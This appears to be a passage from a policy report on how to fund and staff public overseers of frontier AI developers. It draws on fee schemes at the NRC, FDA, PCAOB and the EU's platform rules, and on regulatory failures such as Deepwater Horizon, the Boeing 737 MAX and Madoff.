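The NRC expects to collect $188.2 million of this from charges for specific services, such as licence reviews and inspections, most of which it bills by the hour. The other $630.6 million comes from annual fees, including about $5.6 million from each operating power reactor. If the NRC expects to bill fewer hours, it raises the annual fees to make up the difference, so a drop in applications doesn't leave it short of money.

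The hourly rate covers much more than the reviewer's pay:

hourly rate = (pay of staff who work directly on cases + support + overheads) ÷ (number of those staff × productive hours each)

For 2026, that is $788.9 million divided by 1,582 staff working 1,481 hours each, or $337 an hour. Pay and benefits for the staff who do the casework make up only 46% of the total, so an AI overseer that billed developers only for its testers' salaries would have to cover more than half of its costs from other sources. The 1,400 hours assumed earlier for an AI regulator look realistic or slightly cautious compared with the NRC's 1,481. At the NRC's rate, the invented regulator's 600-hour test of a new model would cost the developer about $202,000, and a 300-hour incident inquiry about $101,000.

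A regulator's hourly rate can rise while its staff shrinks. The NRC's rose from $318 to $337, mainly because it expected to have 121 fewer staff working directly on cases, largely through resignations. The costs included in the rate fell by 3.3%, but the hours available fell by nearly 9%, so each remaining hour had to cover more of the overheads.

Charging the industry doesn't free the NRC from politicians either, because Congress still sets its budget. Congress has also ordered a reduced rate, now $154 an hour, for companies that apply to build advanced reactors, and taxpayers cover the overheads those companies no longer pay. Under an executive order from President Trump, the NRC is introducing fixed caps on what it can charge for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. The agency expects the caps to make costs predictable and its staff more efficient. But once a difficult review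 reaches its cap, further hours bring in no money from that applicant, which is a bad incentive if the difficulty comes from a safety problem.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation also recovers most of its costs from the industry, largely by charging for its inspectors' time. In both countries the companies pay for the inspectors but can't choose them, so a company gains little by threatening to take its business elsewhere. But it can still complain about every question that adds to its bill, and a regulator that bills by the hour has less reason to finish quickly.

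### Drug-review fees and deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies a fee for each application. For fiscal 2027, the fee for an application that requires clinical data is $4,600,753, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. That is 1.7% less than the year before, even though the agency's base revenue from its drug fees rose almost 6%, to $1.5 billion.

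The FDA sets the fee by dividing part of the revenue it needs by the number of applications it expects, so the fee can fall while revenue rises. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) explains that the expected number is a ten-year average of paid applications. The firm suggests that the fee fell either because the FDA lost staff or because paid applications had recovered. The rise in base revenue makes the second explanation more likely.

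A fee based on a ten-year average of cases could work well for AI when cases increase, because income would rise almost automatically with the workload, even though the average adjusts slowly. Suppose an AI overseer needs $8 million a year for testing and has received 40 models a year for a decade. It charges $200,000 per model. If 80 models arrive, it collects $16 million. The next year's average is 44 models, so the fee drops to about $182,000, and another 80 models bring in $14.5 million. But if developers released only 20 models when the fee was $200,000, income would fall to $4 million, and the overseer would still have to pay its permanent staff.

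In return for the fees, the FDA commits to review times, normally ten months after it accepts a standard application for review. Congress must renew the programme every five years, and the current version runs through September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Each renewal gives companies a chance to press for faster reviews, and the FDA can't easily refuse to negotiate with an industry that pays so much of its costs.

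An AI developer waiting to release a model would value a deadline too, and the overseer would have to hire enough people to meet it. But testers facing a deadline might cut the test short. A sensible rule would start the clock only when the developer has provided all the agreed access, and stop it if the testers find something that needs more work. The developer should owe the fee whether or not it likes the result.

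### The fee behind US company audits

US companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and they pay a separate fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects those firms. Congress created the PCAOB after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the fee will raise $306 million in 2026, of which public companies will pay $280.3 million and broker-dealers the rest. Because audit firms don't pay the fee, they can't reduce the PCAOB's income by withholding it.

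But the fee has not protected the PCAOB from cuts. The PCAOB (2025) adopted a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, which the SEC, the securities regulator that oversees it, approved in January. The budget is 9.4% lower than the previous year's, and the fee is 18.4% lower. The fee will raise $56 million less than the budget, and the board presumably has to cover the difference from reserves or other sources. It expects to end the year with 817 staff, down from 864. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also cut the pay of the board's chair by 52% and of its other members by 42%.

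The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He called control of the budget a check on the board's considerable authority over audit firms, and said that the fee "functions as a tax". He has a point, since a body that could set its own fee without approval would have little reason to save money. But requiring approval also lets a government lighten oversight without repealing any law. A levy on AI developers would have the same weakness, and New York's planned charge for its new AI office could too, depending on who approves the office's budget.

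### The EU's fee on large platforms

The levy closest to AI oversight is the supervisory fee under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission charges it to online platforms and search engines with a monthly audience of at least 10% of the EU's population. The fee must cover the Commission's estimated costs of supervising them. The Commission collects the money at the end of one year to spend in the next, so a platform can't immediately stop an investigation by refusing to pay on time.

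The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of fee-funded supervision in 2025 at €42.6 million. About half paid for staff, equivalent to 138 people working full time. The rest paid for outside expertise, IT systems, equipment and other expenses. In total, the Commission spent about €308,000 per full-time employee, of which only about €153,000 was staff costs.

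The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million. It recruited 80 people that year, but later than planned, and had a surplus of €15.7 million, more than a quarter of the forecast. Guaranteed income did not prevent the hiring delays. The Commission must subtract the surplus from a later year's costs. This keeps it from charging for staff it never hired, but also stops it from building a reserve. For its work in 2026, it charged the platforms €54.8 million.

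Each service's share depends on its average number of monthly users in the EU and the number of days in the year that the rules applied to it:

share before the cap = total costs × (service's users × days covered) ÷ (users × days covered, added up for all services)

The law then caps each provider's total charge at 0.05% of its worldwide net profit in the previous year. If the provider belongs to a group with combined accounts, the group's profit counts. A group with no profit pays nothing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) requires the remaining providers to cover whatever a capped provider doesn't pay, up to their own caps.

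A hypothetical example shows how much the cap can shift the bill between platforms. Suppose supervision costs €50 million and three platforms share it. A and B each have 200 million users and C has 100 million, so their shares before the cap are €20 million, €20 million and €10 million. B made a loss, so it pays nothing. C made a profit of €10 billion, so it pays at most €5 million. A must pay the other €45 million, which is 90% of the bill, although it has only 40% of the users. A's own cap allows this only if its profit was at least €90 billion. If its profit was €60 billion, it would pay at most €30 million, and no platform could be charged the remaining €15 million.

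The Commission justifies the cap as a measure of what a company can afford. The explanatory notes to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.3.2023* (2023) state that the fee shouldn't threaten a provider's viability, and that losses count even if they come from another part of its business. National experts had also pointed out that one service's profit is hard to separate from the rest of the company's. These are decent reasons for sparing a struggling firm, but much weaker ones for sparing a rich company that reports a loss because it is investing heavily.

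In October 2023, Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) reported that neither Amazon nor X would pay a fee for the first year under the Commission's preliminary calculations. Amazon had revenue of $514 billion in 2022 but made a loss. X was publicly fighting regulators over its content moderation. Alphabet and Meta together were due to pay about €31 million of the €45.2 million total. Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, objected that companies could cause regulators a lot of work and still pay nothing, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*.

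### The court rulings and their aftermath

Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled, on procedural grounds, the decisions that set their 2023 fees (General Court of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission had estimated every platform's users with a common method that relied on data from two outside firms. The court accepted that a common method was reasonable, since the companies counted users in different ways. But it ruled that the Commission should have set out the method in a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and national governments can block, rather than in an annex to each company's bill.

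The companies did not get their money back, because the General Court of the European Union reasoned in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) that immediate refunds to TikTok and others with similar cases could leave the Commission without the means to supervise platforms. The court kept the 2023 fee in force until the Commission corrects the method, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. TikTok had also challenged the rules on the profit cap and on shifting unpaid amounts to other companies, but the court annulled the decision without ruling on those points. It therefore remains unclear whether loss-making companies can lawfully pay nothing while their competitors cover the difference.

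Both rulings were under appeal by March 2026, so the 12 months had not begun. In February, *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had moved the task of fixing the method down its list of priorities. By the time of the Commission's report, the number of pending cases over fees for 2023, 2024 and 2025 had risen to 11, including challenges by Google, Amazon and Zalando. Every company had nevertheless paid its 2025 fee on time.

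The sums at stake are small for these companies. Meta expected to pay about €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Meta and TikTok sued anyway, which suggests that AI developers would also contest a levy, even a small one. The best protection is for the law to specify the method of counting and let the overseer keep the money while the courts decide.

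OpenAI may soon have to pay a DSA fee, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The designation takes effect after four months, so a charge for 2026 could cover only a few weeks, and OpenAI would owe nothing if its accounts for the previous year showed a loss. Any fee it paid would fund supervision of platforms, including ChatGPT's search function. The EU AI Office would still depend on the general EU budget to supervise the underlying model.

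In July 2025, the Commission decided not to charge a fee like the DSA's under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies, according to Storyboard18's *EU rules out supervisory fee for big tech under Digital Markets Act* (2025).

### What a levy on AI developers would cost

Suppose a public overseer has 160 staff, the number that Pour Demain recommended for the EU AI Office, at an assumed $200,000 each. It also spends $20 million a year on testing:

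160 × $200,000 + $20 million = $52 million

The $52 million comes to $325,000 per employee, close to what the Commission spends under the DSA, converted to dollars. Press reports in August 2026 put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of about $105 billion. That figure is unaudited and extrapolated from a short period's sales. At that revenue, a charge of 0.05% would cover the whole $52 million. Even if revenue were half that, a charge of 0.1% would be enough.

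The same percentage of profit would raise far less. To pay $52 million under a cap like the DSA's, the two companies would need combined profits of $104 billion, or nearly all of their revenue. If a fifth of their revenue were profit, they would pay at most about $10.5 million. If both reported losses, they would pay nothing, even if their models caused many incidents.

A charge also needs a base, the quantity that determines each company's share. The next table divides the $52 million among three invented developers. A has 70% of the group's revenue, B 29% and C 1%. A and B each use 45% of the computing power spent on training, and C uses 10%. A and B release four models each, while C releases eight small ones. The overseer spends 30% of its casework hours on A, 50% on B, which has had several incidents, and 20% on C.

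| Base | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $36.4 million | $15.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Training compute | $23.4 million | $23.4 million | $5.2 million |
| Number of models | $13 million | $13 million | $26 million |
| Hours used | $15.6 million | $26 million | $10.4 million |

Revenue is the easiest base to audit and the most favorable to C, but it is a poor guide to how much oversight work each developer causes. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so counting all of their revenue would make them pay for much of the oversight of OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting only AI revenue would invite disputes about how much of a search engine's income comes from AI.

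Training compute reflects the size of a company's development effort, including models it never sells. But the overseer would have to check the companies' own figures, and a developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with less compute would pay less. The number of models is the worst base of the four. C would pay half of the total because of its small releases, and any developer could cut its bill by combining several updates into one or by using a model internally without releasing it.

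Billing by hours used is the fairest way to charge each company for the work it causes, and it rewards developers that keep good records and answer questions promptly. But a company might hesitate to report an incident if the report led to a bill. A bill of $101,000 for an inquiry wouldn't deter a company the size of Anthropic but might deter a much smaller one. The overseer could avoid this by not charging for the initial review of incidents that companies report themselves.

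A mix of hourly bills and annual charges, like the NRC's, looks best. The NRC gets about 23% of its fee income from services and 77% from annual charges. The same split of the $52 million would be about $12 million from hourly bills and $40 million from an annual charge based on revenue. The annual charge would pay for permanent staff between cases, and the hourly bills would bring in extra money during a surge.

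### Separating payment from choice

When the audited company pays the auditor directly, the two can agree on a fee that fits the job without waiting for a legislature or a donor. Anthropic pays Accenture this way, and companies will pay for the Illinois audits the same way. But the company can also replace an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes.

With a pooled fund, each developer would still pay, through an annual charge, but would no longer choose its evaluator. An independent administrator would decide what each company's assessment should cover, pick a qualified evaluator without conflicts of interest, and pay that evaluator for its hours, whatever it concluded. The developer could object to an evaluator because of a specific conflict, but it couldn't ask for a more lenient evaluator.

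At the earlier estimates, five thorough audits would cost $25 million a year. Computing at $400,000 per audit and an assumed $1 million for administration would bring the total to $28 million, or $5.6 million per developer if they split it equally. Buying the computing through the fund would stop a developer from reducing an evaluator's free computing allowance after an unfavorable finding.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and other economists, auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central pool. They became far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories polluted less.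 The researchers also had some readings checked a second time and later paid auditors for accuracy, so the central pool doesn't explain all of the improvement. Careless auditors may also be harder to catch in AI, because judging whether a model is deceptive is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

The shortage of evaluators would limit an AI fund more than anything in its design. By the earlier estimate, the equivalent of about 31 specialists are available for legally required audits, but five thorough audits need 50. Randomly assigning evaluators every year would also waste time, because each new team would have to learn the company's systems. Keeping the same evaluator for, say, three years before rotating would be a reasonable compromise.

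METR would face an awkward choice, because it refuses money from AI companies and the pool would consist entirely of their money. It could reasonably treat a compulsory charge differently from a voluntary payment, since the companies couldn't withhold it. That argument fails if the developers control the fund. If they could vote on its size or appoint its administrator, they could weaken every audit at once without influencing auditors individually.

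### Small firms, users and bad years

A levy could burden small firms. If ten developers split the $52 million equally, each would pay $5.2 million, which is about 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and almost nothing for Google. At 0.05% of revenue, the smaller company would pay $250,000. A legislature could also exempt firms below a threshold, as California does with many of its duties for frontier developers. The NRC discounts fees for small businesses and exempts nonprofit educational institutions from some fees. Congress lets it exclude the cost of these discounts and exemptions, about $24 million in 2026, from what it must recover from the industry. This is fairer than the DSA's method, which makes competitors pay that cost, though a small AI developer with a dangerous model would still need oversight.

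Companies might well pass the charge on to their customers, but customers would hardly notice, since 0.05% of a $20 monthly subscription is one cent. They would notice the cost of complying with the overseer's demands, such as paying engineers to answer its questions or delaying a release. Those costs exist whoever funds the overseer. Under an appropriation, people who never use AI would also help pay for the oversight.

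A more serious objection is that the overseer's budget would depend on the industry's prosperity. If the law fixed the rate at 0.05% and the two companies' revenue halved, the overseer would lose $26 million a year. That could happen just as struggling developers were cutting their own safety teams, when outside checks would matter most. A boom would give the overseer more money than it could spend well and a reason to welcome the industry's growth.

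The DSA and NRC avoid most of this by working out the costs first and then dividing them among the companies. When revenue falls, the rate rises and the overseer's income stays the same. But with only a few companies paying, one bankruptcy could leave a large gap mid-year, and the remaining companies would resent paying for a failed rival. A reserve of six months' costs, or $26 million in this example, would give the overseer time to finish its current cases while the legislature decided who should cover the rest. Building it over five years would add $5.2 million a year to the levy, or about 0.005% of the two companies' reported revenue.

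## What happened when duties outgrew means

Some older regulators were given duties that grew faster than their staff or budgets, and AI overseers may face the same problem. Five such regulators were responsible, respectively, for inspecting oil platforms, mortgage companies, aircraft designs, nuclear material and council accounts. Official reviewers have described all five in detail, though mostly after something had gone wrong.

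### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, inspected offshore drilling and production. The law required yearly inspections, plus some unannounced ones.

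The department's OCS Safety Oversight Board counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54. At 1,400 productive hours per inspector, each facility could get about 26 hours of an inspector's time a year, including paperwork and the helicopter trip. In the Pacific, five inspectors covered 23 facilities, which allowed about 300 hours per facility.

The Gulf had nearly the same number of inspectors as in 1985, though the number of producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet had risen from 65 to 602. The board also cites a consultant's finding that, across all the agency's offshore work, leasing had risen 200% since 1982 while staff had fallen 36% since 1983. If the work grew in proportion to leasing, each employee had about 4.7 times as much to cover (3 ÷ 0.64). Leasing is a rough measure of the work, because a company can hold a lease without drilling.

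Inspectors working alone carried out 41% of inspections in 2009 and had to rely on a company representative to observe some of the safety tests. Almost half of the inspectors surveyed thought they had too little training, and some relied on the industry to explain the equipment they were inspecting. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify permits rose 71% in four years. Engineers told the board that some companies phoned one district office after another until someone approved their request.

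It is harder to show that more inspectors would have prevented the blowout. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that increased the risk, seven of which saved time. MMS had approved only one of the nine, the plan to set a cement plug unusually deep. More engineers in the permit office might have questioned that plan. MMS inspectors had visited the rig on April 1 and found no violations. A monthly visit was unlikely to catch a decision that BP's engineers made onshore a few days before the accident.

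The commission also describes a political failure. MMS had tried under several administrations to make companies adopt a documented safety management system, but the industry objected, and the rule took effect only after the disaster. More inspectors would not have overcome that opposition. The commission wanted the industry to pay for its regulators, partly because future Congresses would then have less incentive to cut the regulators' budgets. The National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) reports that the agency that took over the inspections had a budget of about $188 million in fiscal 2020, only part of which came from the industry's fees and rents.

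### The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) supervised only two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against losses on them. OFHEO had to check that both were financially sound. The companies paid its costs, but it could spend only what Congress appropriated each year. American Banker's *Given Opening, Housing Agency Regulator Makes Budget Pitch* reports that in the mid-1990s, members of Congress balked at giving OFHEO $857,000 for experienced analysts and examiners on top of its $15 million budget.

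OFHEO's work was becoming more difficult. In its fiscal 2001 budget request, HUD, OFHEO's parent department, described the companies' broad use of the most sophisticated derivatives on the market. HUD's *Administrative Provision*, a proposal for fiscal 2003, would have funded OFHEO directly, like other financial regulators, so that it could respond to rapid changes at the two companies. Congress instead continued to vote on OFHEO's funding each year.

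On June 4, 2003, OFHEO, the federal regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, told Congress that its examinations had found both companies "financially sound and well-managed", according to the record of a Senate Banking Committee hearing. Freddie Mac replaced its three top executives within days, and later that year it corrected its past earnings by about $5 billion.

After the scandal, the White House asked Congress to raise OFHEO's funding by 48%, to $59.2 million (National Mortgage News, *White House Seeks More Money for OFHEO*). But senators wanted to reserve 60% of the budget for licensed auditors and audit support, and OFHEO complained that this might hamper its supervision (National Mortgage News, *OFHEO Questions Funding Restrictions*). By 2007 it had spent more than $16 million, a quarter of its budget, on cases against former executives (National Mortgage News, *OFHEO Spending Heavily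 on Litigation*). A good part of the new money therefore went to investigating old misconduct while the housing market was starting to decline.

OFHEO's budget roughly quadrupled in about a dozen years, from $15 million to $66.1 million. The mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed also roughly quadrupled, from about $1.3 trillion to about $5 trillion. Comparing the regulator's budget with the industry's size would therefore have shown no problem, even though the budget increases came late and the companies' finances had become much more complicated.

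In September 2008, the government took control of both companies and eventually put about $190 billion into them. In *Testimony of James B. Lockhart*, Lockhart (2010) told the commission investigating the financial crisis about flaws in the regulatory structure he had inherited as OFHEO's last director. One was that the law set a very low minimum for capital, 0.45% of the mortgages the companies guaranteed for others, and gave OFHEO little power to raise it. A larger staff could have documented the danger better, but OFHEO still couldn't have ordered the companies to hold much more capital.

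### Delegating certification to Boeing

A regulator with too few experts can also ask the company to do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that new aircraft are safe, has long delegated some of this work to manufacturers' employees. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. If each person in that office worked 1,400 hours a year, the office had about 42 hours a year for each of these Boeing employees.

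The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. This would have lowered the office's load ratio without any new hires, because checks that Boeing performs no longer count as FAA work.

The MAX had new flight control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change.

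Majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture. The committee documented several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not pass on important safety information. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but Boeing made no adequate change and the FAA never heard about the concerns. Democrats wrote the report, but the inspector general also criticized the arrangement in *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021).

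An expert committee set up by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation, warning that radical changes could undermine the expertise behind aviation's "remarkable level of safety", as FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports. Decades of safe flying supported its view. Replacing all 1,500 Boeing employees with government engineers at an assumed $200,000 each would also cost $300 million a year, and the FAA would have to recruit many of them from Boeing.

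The MAX is stronger evidence against delegating with too few expert supervisors than against delegation itself. An FAA engineer doesn't need to repeat a routine seat belt test, but someone at the agency has to notice when a part that looked routine has become dangerous. That takes engineers who know the aircraft and have time to ask about it. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

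### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure material, apply seals and maintain cameras. Member states held its budget to roughly zero real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, when they approved an increase, and have allowed little real growth since.

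The agency measures its workload partly in "significant quantities", each roughly enough material that a country might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. In 2023, it had more than 230,000 of these under safeguards, about a fifth more than in 2014. It also had to cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, where its inspectors spent about 14,000 days, an average of less than 11 days per location. The regular safeguards budget was about €150 million.

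An independent commission chaired by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, warned in 2008 that the IAEA had too little money for its growing duties and suggested that its budget might need to double by 2020. The budget didn't double, and the agency got by with remote cameras, voluntary contributions from richer members, and fewer routine visits to countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Some of this was sensible, because a camera in a spent-fuel store can replace many trips. But voluntary contributions are as uncertain as the donations that METR relies on.

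The best-known failures of the International Atomic Energy Agency are poor evidence of whether its budget was adequate. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been pursuing nuclear weapons in secret, partly at sites next to those they had been visiting. Under the rules of the time, they had looked mainly at material Iraq had declared. The agency responded by asking countries to accept a new agreement with wider rights of access. Inspections under the agreement cost more, but they found things that inspectors could not have found by visiting declared stores more often.

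### England's council audits

The clearest record of a growing backlog comes from local audit in England. Until 2015, a public body called the Audit Commission appointed auditors for councils, police forces and other local bodies, set their fees and, for most of its history, employed many of the auditors itself. The government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the commission. In 2012, the commission transferred its audit staff to private firms, and fees fell by about 40%, then fell again in later contracts.

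Shortly after firms agreed to low prices, the hours needed for each audit went up. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the audit regulator pressed firms to audit more thoroughly, which for councils meant longer checks of property values and pensions. Councils had also made riskier investments to replace lost government grants. Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government in 2020, found that fees were at least 25% too low and that fewer than 100 senior auditors were qualified to sign off the accounts.

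| Financial year | Share of audits finished on time |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 87% |
| 2018/19 | 57% |
| 2019/20 | 45% |
| 2020/21 | 9% |
| 2021/22 | 12% |
| 2022/23 | 1% |

The deadline moved several times, so small differences between years mean little. The pandemic accounts for some of the delay, but the share of audits finished on time had fallen by 30 percentage points before it began. The backlog peaked at 918 overdue audits in September 2023. For the latest year, auditors had finished five out of 467 audits on time.

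Audit fees for 2023/24 rose by about 150%, but capacity recovered more slowly because Deloitte and BDO had already left the market and newcomers needed time to train staff. The government eventually set final deadlines, starting in December 2024, by which auditors had to publish an opinion even if they hadn't finished. Hundreds of councils received a "disclaimer", in which the auditor doesn't say whether the accounts are right. The disclaimers removed most of the backlog from the statistics without resolving the uncertainty about the councils' money. Auditors now need several years to rebuild assurance, because they can't easily confirm a year's opening balance if nobody checked the previous year's closing balance.

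The reforms planned for 2026 partly reverse the abolition. A new Local Audit Office, which the government wanted to open in the autumn, is to appoint auditors, set fees, oversee quality and eventually carry out some audits itself. Fourteen years after the public body gave up its own auditors, ministers had therefore concluded that private firms alone could not supply enough.

### When only the supervision changes

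None of these cases can show what would have happened with more staff. Two studies come closer because they compare firms that were alike except for how closely they were checked.

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied US thrifts, which are lenders that take savings and make mortgage loans. In 1983, the regional office that supervised thrifts in Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of its 48 supervisory staff, 37 didn't move with it. Examinations fell by about a third over the next two years, as the office slowly hired replacements. Supervisory offices elsewhere kept their staff, and the federal rules on thrifts were the same across the country.

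Kandrac and Schlusche compared how thrifts inside and outside the district changed after the move. Those that had lost their supervisors grew faster and put more money into risky property lending, and more of them later failed. Since the office moved for reasons unrelated to the thrifts' risk taking, the most likely explanation is that weaker supervision led them to take more risks. The extra risk taking began before oil prices collapsed in 1986, which counts against the obvious rival explanation, a Texas economy full of property speculation and then badly hurt by falling oil prices.

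The loss of staff was unusually harmful because it came just as thrifts had more ways to take risks, after Congress gave them new freedom to invest in 1982. The effect might be much smaller in a stable industry. Examinations fell by only a third when more than three-quarters of the staff had gone, because replacements kept many visits going. But new examiners are easier to fool, and a count of visits would not have shown that.

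David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) had an even cleaner comparison, because California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. They matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't picked. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or a company's chances of survival. They estimated that the average inspection saved about $355,000 in injury costs and lost earnings over five years, far more than an inspector's visit costs.

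Together, the two studies are good evidence that inspections change how firms behave, and that firms respond within a year or two when inspections decline. They are weaker evidence about disasters, because they concern workplace injuries, which are common enough to count, and hazards such as a missing machine guard, which an inspector can spot in a morning. We can't estimate from either study how many extra engineers the FAA would have needed to find the flaw in MCAS.

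### Failures that headcount does not explain

Inquiries after disasters tend to overstate the role of money, because almost any regulator looks underfunded to an investigator who knows what it missed. Suppose 60 out of 100 regulators are short of staff, but staffing has no effect on the risk of disaster. If each regulator has a 5% chance of a disaster over ten years, there will be about five disasters, about three of them at understaffed regulators. The inquiries into those three will correctly report that inspectors were overworked, but they will be wrong if they conclude that overwork caused the disaster. To find out whether it did, they would need to compare how often understaffed and well-staffed regulators failed.

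The US Securities and Exchange Commission's handling of Bernard Madoff is the best-documented oversight failure in which staff time was not obviously short. Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money, and his customers' statements showed a total of about $65 billion when it collapsed in December 2008. The commission's inspector general, David Kotz, reported in August 2009 that the commission had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business since 1992. It had carried out three examinations and two investigations, but none of the teams had checked whether his trades existed.

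Investigators could have checked Madoff's trades quickly, because he claimed to trade large amounts of stock and a central depository in New York records who holds US shares. In 2006 he gave them his account number there and assumed they would catch him the next Monday, but they never asked the depository about his trades. An earlier team of examiners had drafted a letter asking another regulator for independent trading data, but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

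Kotz found that many of the staff were inexperienced and knew little about Madoff's kind of trading. They accepted implausible answers from Madoff, who was famous and had helped build the stock market's electronic systems. They were suspicious of a detailed complaint by the analyst Harry Markopolos, partly because he might earn a reward. Two offices of the commission examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until he told them.

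Workload did play some part. Managers interrupted one of the examinations so that staff could work on the mutual fund scandal, and an examiner with more time might have sent the letter. But the commission spent far more hours on Madoff than the right check required. Twice as many people reading the documents he gave them would probably still have missed the fraud, because the trades in those documents were invented.

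Macondo and OFHEO also partly fit this pattern, since Macondo's regulator couldn't get a safety rule past the industry and OFHEO couldn't set adequate capital requirements. Lack of money best explains the English audits, where the shortage of auditors is itself the failure. A fair reading of all six cases is that a staff shortage makes failure more likely and slower to discover, but a well-staffed overseer can still fail if it lacks the power to act, relies on the company's own evidence, or doesn't know which question matters.

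### How far the cases apply to AI developers

The cases differ in how closely they resemble the oversight of frontier AI.

| Feature | Closest case | Does it apply to frontier AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Very few firms, each hard to replace | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Yes |
| Technology that changes faster than the rules | Deepwater drilling | Yes, and faster |
| Knowledge held mainly by the firm | Boeing | Yes |
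| A small supply of qualified checkers | English council audits | Yes |
| Settled standards for what to check | Aviation, council accounts | No |
| Frequent harm that researchers can count | Workplace safety | Only for minor incidents |
| A legal right to enter | Offshore drilling, thrifts | For some public bodies only |

An overseer of so few firms can get to know each one well, but that doesn't protect it from their political influence. OFHEO oversaw its two companies for more than a decade, and they were important enough to have powerful allies in Congress, which controlled its budget. Five AI developers could have similar influence. Having few firms also limits what an overseer can learn by comparing them. An unusual training practice at one AI company may have no counterpart elsewhere, a problem less likely to arise for an overseer of 3,000 oil platforms.

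AI changes fast enough to leave much less time for correction. Measured by leasing, the workload per MMS employee took about 25 years to grow to 4.7 times its starting level. An AI overseer with a constant staff and a caseload that doubled every year would see the same increase in a little over two years, which is about as long as the Dallas office needed to recover and shorter than many government budget plans. The lesson from OFHEO applies here too, because an overseer that receives money after a scandal will spend it investigating the previous generation of models.

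The Boeing case matters most for AI overseers that could save time by having developers run some of their tests. Developers already run many safety tests of their own. At the FAA's ratio of one overseer to 33 company employees, METR's six people at Anthropic could oversee about 200. The Boeing crashes show why it would be a mistake to treat that ratio as safe, especially when an AI developer's employees have no legal duty to act for the regulator.

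Repeating some of the company's tests would help. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results and the overseer reruns 20 at random. If a tenth of the results are wrong, the overseer has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only two of the 200 are wrong, the chance is about 19%. Rerunning tests is therefore a good way to catch careless testing, but not to catch one dangerous change that the company didn't mention, as happened with MCAS. To catch such a change, the overseer needs people who follow the model's development and can ask why something changed. It also needs some evidence that doesn't come from the company, and the Madoff case suggests getting this evidence first. It might come from the records of the cloud provider that rents computers to the developer.

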